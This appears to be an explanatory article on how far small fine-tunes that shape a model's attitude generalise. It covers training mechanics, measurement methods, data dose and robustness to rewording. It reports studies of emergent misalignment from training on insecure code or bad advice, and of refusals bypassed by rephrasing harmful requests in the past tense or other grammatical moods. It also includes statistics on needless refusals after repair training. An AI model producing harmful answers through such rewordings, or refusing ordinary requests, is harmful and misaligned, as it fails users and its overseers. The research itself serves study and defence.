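# How far a small fine-tune that shapes a model's stance generalises beyond its examples

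## What a stance-shaping fine-tune is and how its reach is measured

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by picking one token after another. Pretraining on an enormous body of text gives the model most of its knowledge, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Fine-tuning means training it again on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. For example, a law firm might want it to write contracts in the firm's house style, or a health service might want it to stay calm with frightened patients.

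A model's stance is the attitude it takes towards a user or a subject, such as warm, sceptical, deferential or partisan. Training a model to stay calm, for example, changes its stance. Stance is distinct from knowledge. Two models may both contain the fact that antibiotics do not kill viruses, but when a user asks for antibiotics to treat a cold, one may correct the mistake while the other lets it pass. The response policy is the rule that the designers want a set of examples to teach.

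Suppose a developer writes 200 short conversations about health. In each one, a user states something false, such as that cold weather causes colds, and the assistant politely corrects it and gives a reason. In forty of them, the user repeats the claim and the assistant politely maintains its correction. The response policy is "correct false beliefs politely even when the user insists". A model fine-tuned on these conversations may answer millions of questions that resemble none of the 200. The reach of the fine-tune is how the model behaves on those other questions.

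### How the training works

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, which trains the model to reproduce the answers in the examples. Each conversation splits into a prompt, *x*, and a target answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ and onwards to the last, *y*<sub>T</sub>. The training program feeds the model the prompt and the first part of the answer, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. It does this for every token of the answer and adds up the negative logarithms. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the resulting loss, averaged over the examples, as

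$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and π for the probabilities it assigns. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss. At a probability of 0.6 it adds about 0.5. The sum normally leaves out the user's words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reason: the model should learn to write the reply, and a loss on the prompt would also train it to predict what users ask.

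The program then takes a gradient step. It works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. At the model's output, the step raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. With 200 conversations, one per step, four epochs make 800 steps.

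This procedure treats each demonstrated token as the only right one, although Xie and colleagues point out that it is rarely the only valid continuation. If a target answer opens with "I can see why people think that", the training lowers the probability of "That's a very common belief", which is just as polite. The model is therefore trained on wording as well as attitude, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

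Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs fewer computing resources, and many experiments use it. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have a shorter side, called the rank, of 16, then *B* and *A* together have about 131,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in *W*. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and removing *BA* restores that model.

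Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium data sets, provided that it is applied to all the layers, the learning rate is about ten times higher and the batches stay small. For supervised training, it compared the two methods by their loss. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined the weight matrices and found that the two methods change them in structurally very different ways. The two methods could therefore reach the same loss and still differ in how far a stance generalises.

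### Why the examples do not settle the rule

Many rules would produce the same 200 answers. One is the policy the developer intended. Another is to correct false beliefs about health and treat all other subjects as before. A third is to contradict, in a kind voice, whatever the user asserts. This rule fits the examples because every user in the set is wrong, and it can be detected only when a user says something true. The model might also learn to repeat what public health bodies say, or adopt the whole character of a patient family doctor, which would then carry over to conversations about unrelated subjects such as tax.

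The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in the 200 answers, so it doesn't distinguish between these rules, however much they differ elsewhere. If each answer is 150 tokens long, the set tests 30,000 predictions, while the model has billions of weights. Machine learning researchers call the general problem underspecification, the subject of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The developer can rule out particular rules by adding examples. Fifty conversations in which the user is right and the assistant agrees would eliminate the habit of contradiction, but they wouldn't resolve the family doctor case.

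The model's behaviour on new prompts must then come from something besides the fit to the examples, such as associations formed in pretraining or the path the gradient steps took. Computing the loss on held-out answers doesn't help much either. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that as fine-tuning went on, the model's predictions of held-out answers got worse while the quality of its own answers improved, so they chose when to stop by reading its output on 50 test questions. To find out which rule a model has learned, an experimenter has to prompt it and score the replies.

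### Distances from the examples

Experimenters choose test prompts at several distances from the training set. In the running example they might look like this.

| Distance | A test prompt |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompt, same subject | A user believes that sugar makes children hyperactive, a myth absent from the 200 conversations |
| Rewording | The same belief in slang, inside a long anecdote, or taken for granted in a question about party food |
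| Adversarial framing | The user flatters the model, claims to be a paediatrician, or asks it to play a character who agrees |
| Other subject | A user believes that Napoleon was unusually short |
| Other kind of task | A user asks for a summary of an article that contains an error, or for comments on a business plan built on one |

The order is only rough, since a hostile prompt about colds may be harder for the model than a friendly one about Napoleon. The developer wants the policy to hold across the first three rows, so a failure there is a reliability problem. A change in the last two rows is spillover, which may be welcome, as when the model also corrects errors about history, or unwelcome, as when it starts to correct the opinions in a poem.

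Testing a fine-tuned model only on questions close to its training examples can overstate or understate the fine-tune's reach. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports on models trained on liberal or conservative conversations and tested on direct political questions, broader questions of worldview and a task that measures gender bias. The political shift was smaller on questions further from the training material, but it still affected the gender-bias task.

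### Shift, breadth and amplification

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, supplied definitions that suit stances of many kinds, though they devised them for small sets of opinionated answers about subjects such as economics and music. The basic quantity is the shift on a single prompt *p*:

$$\Delta(p) = \bar{s}_{\text{after}}(p) - \bar{s}_{\text{before}}(p)$$

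Here *s* is a score along some dimension, such as left to right or credulous to corrective. The bar means an average over several answers to the same prompt, since a model's answers vary between runs. "After" refers to the fine-tuned model and "before" to the model it started from.

Breadth is the range of subjects absent from training on which the mean shift differs measurably from zero. Graham and colleagues count a subject when the 95 per cent confidence interval for its mean shift excludes zero. They calculate this interval by repeatedly resampling the prompts within each subject.

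Amplification is the shift produced by fine-tuning minus the shift produced by few-shot prompting, which places a handful of examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The experimenters prompt the original model with five question-and-answer pairs from the training set and average over five random draws of the pairs. They also tell the prompted model to keep the same perspective on all topics, because without that instruction prompting would look weaker than it is.

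In this invented example, a score of 0 means the model accepts the false belief and 1 means it clearly corrects it. On the Napoleon prompt, five answers from the original model average 0.40 and five from the fine-tuned model average 0.80, a shift of +0.40. Three other history prompts give shifts of +0.30, +0.20 and +0.10, so the mean shift for history is +0.25. The test also covers two other subjects.

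| Subject | Shift after fine-tuning (95% interval) | Shift with five examples in the prompt | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | +0.25 (+0.14 to +0.36) | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Personal finance | +0.18 (+0.07 to +0.29) | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| Cooking | +0.06 (−0.03 to +0.15) | +0.05 | +0.01 |

The fine-tune has spread to two of the three subjects. Five examples in the prompt would have predicted the spread to history reasonably well, but barely predicted the spread to finance. In real results, the gap between fine-tuning and prompting also varies by subject. In one left-leaning model from Graham and colleagues, fine-tuning shifted answers on history before 1900 by 0.22, while prompting shifted them by 0.12. On criminal justice, the shifts were 0.18 and 0.19, so fine-tuning added nothing beyond prompting.

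Measured breadth depends on which subjects the experimenter includes, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge, and on how many prompts each subject has, since more prompts make smaller shifts detectable. With twenty subjects and 95 per cent intervals, about one will appear to move by chance even if the training did nothing. A mean near zero can also result from large shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. Amplification compares a model fine-tuned on 200 examples with one prompted with five, so part of the gap may come from the number of examples rather than the method. An experimenter could separate the two by putting all 200 examples in the prompt, since 200 answers of 150 words come to 30,000 words, which many current models can accept.

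### Controls, forced choices and judges

A shift between the original and the fine-tuned model shows that training changed something, but not that the stance in the examples caused the change, since any fine-tune also alters length, format and tone. To isolate the effect of the stance, the fine-tuned model can be compared with a matched control, a second model trained on the same questions with the same settings but with answers that lack the stance. In the economics experiment, the control learned from deliberately balanced answers, yet it still moved to the right of the original on all ten political subjects, by between 0.02 and 0.11. By the definition of breadth, this shift had spread to every subject. On criminal justice, the right-leaning model moved by 0.32 and the control by 0.11, so about two thirds of the shift can be attributed to the slant.

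The effect that a comparison isolates depends on the control. For the 200 health conversations, a control with blunt corrections would isolate the effect of politeness. A control with polite replies that let the mistake stand would isolate the effect of correcting, but it would also train deference, which is itself a stance. Every set of answers conveys some attitude, so a control can rule out only some explanations.

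Scores for open-ended answers usually come from a model judge, a second language model with written scoring instructions. A judge can grade thousands of replies, and its scores can agree with people's about as well as people agree with one another. In the *LIMA* experiments, Zhou and colleagues found 78 to 79 per cent agreement between GPT-4 and human raters, and 78 to 82 per cent among the humans. If a judge scores too high by the same amount before and after training, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but an error that depends on style does not. For example, if the judge scores courtesy as correction, a model that has only become more courteous will appear to have learned the policy. Graham and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both as the model they fine-tuned and as the judge, and they note that the judge's own political leaning may bias the scores.

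Forced-choice questions need no judge, because the model must answer A or B and a simple program counts the letters. Graham and colleagues rewrote their test as 159 such questions and found the same general pattern for the economics models, which is good evidence that the pattern was not an artefact of the judge. The two methods agree less well on the size of a shift, and they sometimes disagree on whether there was one. In a replication on Gemma-3, a smaller open model from Google, the right-leaning economics model shifted by 0.04 according to the judge and by 0.18 in forced choices. A model trained on a snobbish taste for classical music showed no clear political shift according to the judge but moved 0.12 to the right in forced choices. The questions differed as well as the scoring, so the source of the disagreement is uncertain. Forced choice also makes a model take sides where it might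 otherwise have declined to, and it leaves no room for tone or qualification, so it is nearly useless for measuring warmth or politeness.

### Early evidence: PALMS and LIMA

The finding that a very small fine-tuning set can change a model's attitude dates from work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) chose eight sensitive areas, among them health, injustice, relationships and terrorism, and wrote down the position the model should take in each, such as treating beauty as subjective when discussing human appearance. They then trained the model for two epochs on 80 questions with professionally written answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad topics such as history and technology, and ten covered areas where the model had done badly.

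Three human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals, and the benefit grew with model size, up to the largest, which had 175 billion weights. Some gains were modest, with the average rising from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism and from 2.98 to 3.40 on sexual activity. Most measures of general ability stayed within one per cent of the original. The test mainly measured reach beyond the examples, because 34 of its 40 questions had no similar question in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the model was drawing on pretraining text that expressed the same attitudes.

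Solaiman and Dennison used a looser control than a matched one, consisting of 100 passages from books and Wikipedia with lengths drawn from the same distribution as the answers. The control model's toxicity scores fell between those of the original and the fine-tuned model, so good prose alone accounted for some of the improvement. Because the passages were not answers to questions, the experiment cannot show how much the question-and-answer format contributed. They also asked whether examples in the prompt would have had the same effect, but GPT-3's prompt window was too short to test this with the full set. Amplification is a later attempt to answer that question.

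*LIMA* made the case for small fine-tuning sets more widely known. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model of 65 billion weights, which had never been trained as an assistant, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples with varied questions and a uniform style of answer. Human judges rated its replies as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of comparisons, and generally preferred them to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In trials on a smaller model, more varied questions and better answers improved the replies, but using up to sixteen times as much data did not. Adding thirty dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in long conversations from 45 to 76 per cent.

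The data also contained 13 examples of refusing harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the user did not state the harm outright. Zhou and colleagues warned that an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak response. Like PALMS, *LIMA* started from a model with no settled manner. Most developers who shape a stance today start from a finished assistant that already has one, so these early successes may not carry over to their work.

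Zhou and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training that shapes its behaviour towards users, mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They took their results as strong support. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) observes that supporters have meant different things by the hypothesis, and that critics have found tasks on which performance levels off only after a good deal of further training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) directly measured how much of alignment is superficial and concluded that a large part is, but not all. The superficial part was largest for safety and avoiding toxic language, which are closer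 to stance than the mathematics problems also tested.

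## How much data it takes to install a stance

A hundred examples can be enough to change how a model answers questions like those in its training set. In the most direct experiment, a thousand examples produced nearly all the change that nine thousand did. The effect also depends on the training settings, which can determine whether the same hundred examples change a model greatly or barely at all.

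Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, measured how much data it takes to train a model to write replies that sound natural when a speech assistant reads them aloud. They had a language model write 10,000 questions, with answers in simple spoken English, from Wikipedia passages on many subjects. They kept 1,000 for testing and trained several models for five epochs on between 100 and 9,000 of the rest. A reply counted as conversational if it reached 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which rises as words and sentences get shorter. The table gives the percentage of replies to the test questions that were conversational.

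| Model | Learning rate | Untrained | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI's default | 29 | 91 | 97 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI's default | 46 | 90 | 96 | 98 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.001 | 22 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0002 | 22 | 78 | 96 | 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0001 | 22 | 32 | 93 | 97 |

For the two OpenAI models, the first 100 examples produced most of the effect, and the next 8,900 added seven or eight points. After the same 100 examples, the small Llama model ended at 32 or 95 per cent, depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. These Llama results come from a model whose frozen weights were rounded to 8 bits. With 16-bit weights and the lowest learning rate, the model reached only 51 per cent even after 9,000 examples. Marquardt and Brule suspect that rounding noise helped the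 training, but they call this speculative.

Restack, which sells tools for deploying such models, sponsored the work. Each figure comes from a single training run. Reading ease is a weak measure of attitude, since a curt reply in short words would also pass. A policy that depends on judging the user's claim, such as correcting only false beliefs, may well need more examples than a style that applies to every reply.

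### From 50 examples to 6,000

Recent studies of stance vary widely in the size of their training sets. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 answers. They also describe an experiment by Chua and colleagues (2026), who trained the same model on 600 short answers in which it claims to be conscious, mixed with 600 ordinary ones. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used about 3,700 message pairs, in which the replies were rewritten under instructions to include reassurance and caring language without changing the facts.

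The largest training sets come from research on emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained models on 5,400 examples of insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used 6,000 wrong answers in each of several subjects, such as health and car maintenance.

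| What the examples taught | Source | Model | Examples and epochs | Effect on prompts like the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational tone | Marquardt and Brule | GPT-4o-mini | 100, five epochs | From 29% to 91% of replies |
| Accurate food-safety advice in a wellness-magazine tone | Graham and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 100, four epochs | 0.48 towards credulity |
| Snobbish taste for classical music | Graham and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 150, four epochs | 0.18 to the right |
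| Right-leaning economics | Graham and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 200, four epochs | 0.26 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | Graham and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 200, four epochs | 0.24 to the left |
| Claims to be conscious | Chua and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 600, plus 600 ordinary examples | Tested mainly on other opinions |
| Warmth and empathy | *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | Several | About 3,700 message pairs | Tested mainly on accuracy and agreement |
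| Insecure code | Schreiber and Goldstein | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5,400, one epoch | At least 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40 |
| Wrong advice | Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 per subject | Tested mainly on other subjects |

Graham and colleagues measured the shifts in their rows on scales from 0 to 1, but the food-safety scale runs from scientific rigour to credulity and the others run from right to left, so the sizes are not directly comparable. The size of a shift also depends on how close the model already was to the trained stance. Fine-tuning on a hundred plainly scientific answers about food safety moved GPT-4.1 by only 0.01, because it already answered that way.

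The number of examples is a poor guide to the size of the effect. On subjects outside the training set, 50 answers about workplace policy moved GPT-4.1 about 90% as far left as the 200 left-leaning economics answers did. The use of several thousand examples in other training sets doesn't show that a model needs that many. In Schreiber and Goldstein's training runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of the insecure-code task by the eighth step, after 1,024 examples.

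### Examples, tokens, steps and weights

The size of a fine-tune can be measured in distinct examples, tokens, gradient steps or trained weights, and a fine-tune that is small by one measure can be large by another. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared four customer data sets at the company Baseten. Each supplied 5,000 examples, but the average number of tokens in a target answer differed by a factor of about 20.

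The number of steps depends on the batch size, which is the number of examples the program averages over before each weight update. Graham and colleagues used a batch of one, which gave their economics model 800 steps. Schreiber and Goldstein used batches of 128, so one epoch of 5,400 examples gave 43 steps. Their dataset was 27 times larger than the economics model's, but the economics model took almost 19 times as many steps. With 100 examples, Marquardt and Brule's training took only about 16 steps. These counts are not directly comparable, because the learning rate changes how far each step moves the weights and a large batch makes the direction less noisy.

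The rank of a LoRA add-on limits how complex a change it can make to the weights. In trials by O'Neill and colleagues on two of the customer tasks, raising the rank to about 64 lowered the loss on held-out answers, and raising it further made almost no difference. Even at rank 8, the loss was only slightly higher, by at most 0.010.

Far smaller add-ons can still change behaviour broadly. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 add-on to a single weight matrix, and also in models with only half a billion weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 add-on has 8,192 trainable numbers. It can push the layer's output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. That leaves very little room to store separate responses to thousands of questions, so the rest of the network must turn the push into suitable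 sentences.

### Repeating examples or adding new ones

Suppose the developer of the 200 health conversations could write 800 instead. At batch size one, four epochs on 200 conversations and one epoch on 800 both take 800 steps. At 150 tokens an answer, both runs process 120,000 target tokens, but the first run processes the same 30,000 four times, while the second processes each token once.

Repeating the same examples has diminishing returns, because training pushes less on a demonstrated token as its probability rises. If the first pass raises a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.4 on the first pass to 0.1 on the second. Later passes also partly teach the model the exact wording of particular answers. New conversations vary the wording but repeat the courtesy and the correction, so more of the training goes into what the examples have in common.

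Experiments on other kinds of task have produced conflicting results on whether new examples help more than repeated ones. O'Neill and colleagues found that new examples helped more in every comparison. Training on 10,000 examples instead of making more passes over 5,000, with the same total amount of training, lowered the loss on held-out answers by 16 per cent on average. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite for long worked solutions to reasoning problems. Their Olmo3-7B model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on reasoning tests after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200, with the same number of training steps.

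Much of the conflict comes from what the experimenters measured. In both studies, the loss on held-out answers rose with heavy repetition. With O'Neill and colleagues' 5,000-example sets, the loss was lowest after about two epochs, yet a model judge rated the answers after eight epochs as good as or better than those after two. A rising loss shows that the model has grown too confident in particular wordings, which doesn't necessarily make its manner worse.

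A lot of the reasoning gain also came from the model learning the habit of finishing its solutions, rather than learning mathematics. Kopiczko and colleagues' model finished only 24 per cent of its solutions before the length limit after one epoch, but 89 per cent after 32. Such a habit is closer to a stance than to a piece of knowledge, so four passes over 200 conversations could plausibly do nearly as well as 800 new ones on similar prompts, though neither study tested a stance.

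The number of times examples can be repeated before overfitting varies between studies. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports up to 64 repetitions, while O'Neill and colleagues report about two. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that harmful behaviour learned from bad examples levelled off early in Llama-3.1-8B. The share of misaligned answers averaged 31.9 per cent after one epoch, 33.0 after two and 33.5 after three.

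Extra passes over the training data can also damage other abilities. In one of O'Neill and colleagues' customer tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model followed general instructions exactly on 73 per cent of prompts after two epochs, but on 34 per cent after eight. A developer who repeats a small set to strengthen a stance therefore also needs to test ordinary instruction-following.

### What the misalignment experiments add about dose

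Training on bad examples is an extreme case of stance training, but researchers have varied the amount of data more often for it than for warmth or politeness. Most of them measure misconduct outside the training subject, which can take more data to produce than the trained behaviour. In the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found this wider misconduct, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it appeared.

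Wang and colleagues held the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. With health advice, wider misconduct appeared when 25 per cent of the answers were subtly wrong, or 1,500 examples. With code, it appeared at 75 per cent, or 4,500. The remaining examples were correct and trained the model in the other direction, so these figures are not the minimum number of bad examples needed. An internal feature that they link to the misconduct became more active at 5 per cent, or 300 examples, when the misconduct score was still zero. A small number of bad examples may therefore change a model before any test of its answers can detect the change.

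How much the model has learned from the data may be a better measure of dose than the number of examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases misconduct rose roughly with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. They also tried several learning-rate schedules for one model trained on risky financial advice, and none gave markedly better behaviour at the same or a lower training loss. However, loss cannot be compared directly across data sets, because some answers are harder to predict than others.

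Individual examples also differ in their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing a fifth of the bad examples can lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones are removed. A result from one set of 100 examples may therefore partly reflect which examples happened to be chosen, and none of the dose figures for tone or opinion comes with a test of this.

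Results from very small amounts of data need particular care. Wang and colleagues reversed almost all the measured misconduct of a GPT-4o model in 35 training steps of four correct examples each. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly rapid reversal that depended on superficial features of the training text. After the experimenters evened out these features while keeping the meaning, they could again drive the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A control for a small fine-tune should therefore also match the length and format of its answers.

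### How the dose depends on the starting model

A model that already leans towards a stance needs a smaller change to adopt it. Suppose a model opens its reply to a false belief with a correction 5 per cent of the time, and the developer wants 60 per cent. In log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), that is a rise of 3.3, from −2.9 to 0.4. A model that corrects one user in 2,000 starts at −7.6 and has to rise by 8.0. If each training step raised the log-odds by about the same amount, the second model would need more than twice as many steps.

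Fine-tuning on the economics data gives the most direct comparison of two models, though only on subjects other than economics. By two measures, the same examples moved GPT-4.1 at least twice as far as Gemma-3 12B. On the judge's scale, the right-leaning and left-leaning versions of GPT-4.1 ended up 0.36 apart, while Graham and colleagues found a gap of only 0.13 for Gemma. On forced-choice questions, the two GPT-4.1 versions differed by 61 percentage points in how often they chose the left-leaning answer, and the two Gemma versions by 25.

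Oddly, the balanced economics answers moved Gemma 0.06 to the right on the judge's scores, further than the right-leaning answers did. By this measure, the slant of the right-leaning answers contributed nothing to the shift. The slant did have an effect on forced-choice questions, where the balanced answers moved Gemma by only 7 points, far less than the right-leaning answers did.

Gemma may be harder to shift than GPT-4.1, but the two models were also trained differently. GPT-4.1 took 800 steps on one example at a time. Gemma took 100 steps on batches of 16, through a LoRA add-on. Its learning rate was a hundredth of the one O'Neill and colleagues found best for such add-ons, though a larger multiplier on the add-on's output partly offset this. Outsiders cannot match the two procedures because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. Doubling Gemma's training from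 four epochs to eight increased the judged shift only from 0.035 to 0.039 for the right-leaning set and from 0.073 to 0.087 for the left-leaning one. Longer training alone would probably not close the gap, but a higher learning rate might.

Model size has no consistent effect on how much data is needed. Marquardt and Brule trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on conversational tone. After 100 examples, the models reached 95 and 96 per cent at the highest learning rate, and 32 and 35 per cent at the lowest. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, insecure code caused broad misconduct in both training runs for only two of 12 open models, and both of those had more than 200 billion weights. This can't be a general size threshold, because Turner and colleagues found broad misconduct in models with half a billion weights. They trained on bad advice such as risky financial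 tips, which is closer to ordinary conversation than code is, so the threshold may be specific to code.

### Whether examples only bring out what is already there

The superficial alignment hypothesis would explain why so few examples can be enough, since fine-tuning would only have to make an attitude the model can already express its usual one. The weakest form of the hypothesis, that the original model could already express the stance, cannot be false because a language model gives every possible reply some probability. A testable version needs a further claim, such as that a suitable prompt would get the original model to express the stance, or that unfamiliar stances need more examples than familiar ones.

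The prompting results support the first prediction for some stances. On held-out economics questions, five right-leaning examples in the prompt shifted GPT-4.1 by 0.21, compared with 0.26 from fine-tuning. For the left-leaning stance, the shifts were 0.17 and 0.24. But prompting reproduced none of the 0.18 shift from fine-tuning on the classical-music set, and only 0.10 of the 0.48 shift from the food-safety set with the wellness tone.

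Those failures are weak evidence that the stance was missing. GPT-4o-mini could certainly write short sentences, yet it gave conversational replies only 29 per cent of the time when prompted for a conversational tone and a reading-ease score above 60. A stronger test would search systematically for the most effective prompt, including prompts that contain the whole training set.

An experiment with wrong answers also supports the hypothesis. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model on solutions with correct final answers and another on solutions with wrong ones. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong answers did about as well as the other on competition mathematics and better on graduate-level science questions. It could hardly have learned the correct results from those examples, so the training probably organised abilities it already had. However, the wrong solutions may still have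 contained many sound steps, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that they came from harder and therefore more instructive problems.

The hypothesis would be in doubt if a model learned a stance with no precedent in human writing as quickly as a familiar one. A developer could test this by writing 200 conversations in which the assistant is warm to users who mention rivers and brusque to users who mention lakes, then comparing the learning curve with that for ordinary warmth. If the two curves matched, familiarity from pretraining could not explain why so few examples are enough. A more decisive experiment would train two models from scratch on the same text, except that one corpus would lack every passage showing a given stance. If 200 examples then installed the stance equally well in both models, the models must have learned it from those examples.

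## Whether the stance survives rewording, and what variety in the data does

Most results on dose come from test prompts that resemble the training examples. Real users raise the same point as a question, a complaint or an aside, in another language or through another program. A fine-tuned model can lose its stance under these changes, because training ties the answers to whatever the training prompts have in common, including features unrelated to the policy.

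### How a policy attaches to surface features

Suppose every user in the 200 health conversations opens with "I heard that". The phrase then predicts a correction just as well as the falsehood of the belief does. A toy model shows what follows. Let the log-odds that the model corrects the user be

$$z = -2.9 + b + w_1 f + w_2 h$$

where *f* is 1 if the belief is false, *h* is 1 if the prompt contains the phrase, and *b* is a general tendency to correct people. The trainable numbers *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ start at zero, so the model begins by correcting 5 per cent of users. Both *f* and *h* equal 1 in every example, so each gradient step raises all three numbers by the same amount. Each number therefore supplies 1.1 of the 3.3 needed to reach 60 per cent.

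| Prompt after training | Log-odds | Chance of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "I heard that" | 0.4 | 60% |
| False belief, other wording | −0.7 | 33% |
| True belief, "I heard that" | −0.7 | 33% |
| True belief, other wording | −1.8 | 14% |

Without the phrase, the model corrects about half as many false beliefs. It also contradicts a third of the users who open with the phrase and are right. Varied openings would weaken the link to the phrase, and examples in which the user is right would weaken the general tendency to correct users. A real network has far more features and picks up some more readily than others, so it would not weight them equally.

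Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report a real case of misplaced correction. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. They built a program that searches for such failures by combining features of prompts, such as a demand for a yes-or-no answer, and keeping the combinations that work best. It selected 75 prompts for each model, and the share that produced an unwarranted contradiction was 52 per cent for Haiku 4.5, 23 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Because these prompts came from a deliberate search, the rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would meet the problem. When the researchers reworded each of the worst prompts in 20 ways, most kinds of failure became only slightly rarer, which shows that the triggers were broader than particular strings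 of words.

### Tense and grammar

Much of the evidence on rewording concerns refusals of harmful requests. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that models from several companies refused nearly all the harmful requests in a test set when asked directly, but answered many of them after a program rewrote them as questions about the past.

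They then tried to fix the weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, paired each with the same one-sentence refusal, and tested the fine-tuned model on 50 other requests. They also mixed in varying numbers of ordinary conversations to stop the model from refusing too much. In the table, a harmful request counts as answered if at least one of 20 attempts succeeded. They measured needless refusals on 100 harmless prompts about similar topics.

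| Refusals as a share of the training set | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | Past-tense harmful requests answered | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The repair also worked on requests outside the training set, so the model had not just memorised the 394 examples. But the same examples raised needless refusals by 3 to 58 percentage points, depending on the other data in the training mix. Every reworded example ended in a refusal, and a model can fit such data by refusing anything that sounds sensitive. Adding harmless past-tense questions on the same topics, with helpful answers, would make that rule fit the data less well.

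Models are also vulnerable to grammatical changes other than tense. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 harmful requests in eight grammatical forms on 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For every model, the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts was higher with the model's worst form than with plain commands, by 15 to 71 percentage points. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

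The models still recognised harm when requests were reworded. Klerings and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity during commands, and it identified harmful requests about equally well in every form, with around 70 per cent accuracy. In a small Gemma model, they found an internal feature that responds to imperative verbs. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered, compared with 18 per cent when they strengthened randomly chosen features. Three other models almost never refused everyday commands, so the command form alone was not enough to trigger refusal. The models seem to have learned a rule closer to "refuse if the request is harmful and phrased as a command" than to "refuse if the request is harmful".

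The training data may explain the weakness. In the data sets behind three families of open models, between 59 and 87 per cent of prompts ended in a command, depending on the family and the stage of training. To test whether this imbalance was the cause, Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model of 8 billion weights on an instruction data set in which 1 per cent of examples concerned safety. One version of the data set phrased all the safety prompts as commands, and another used a mixture of forms.

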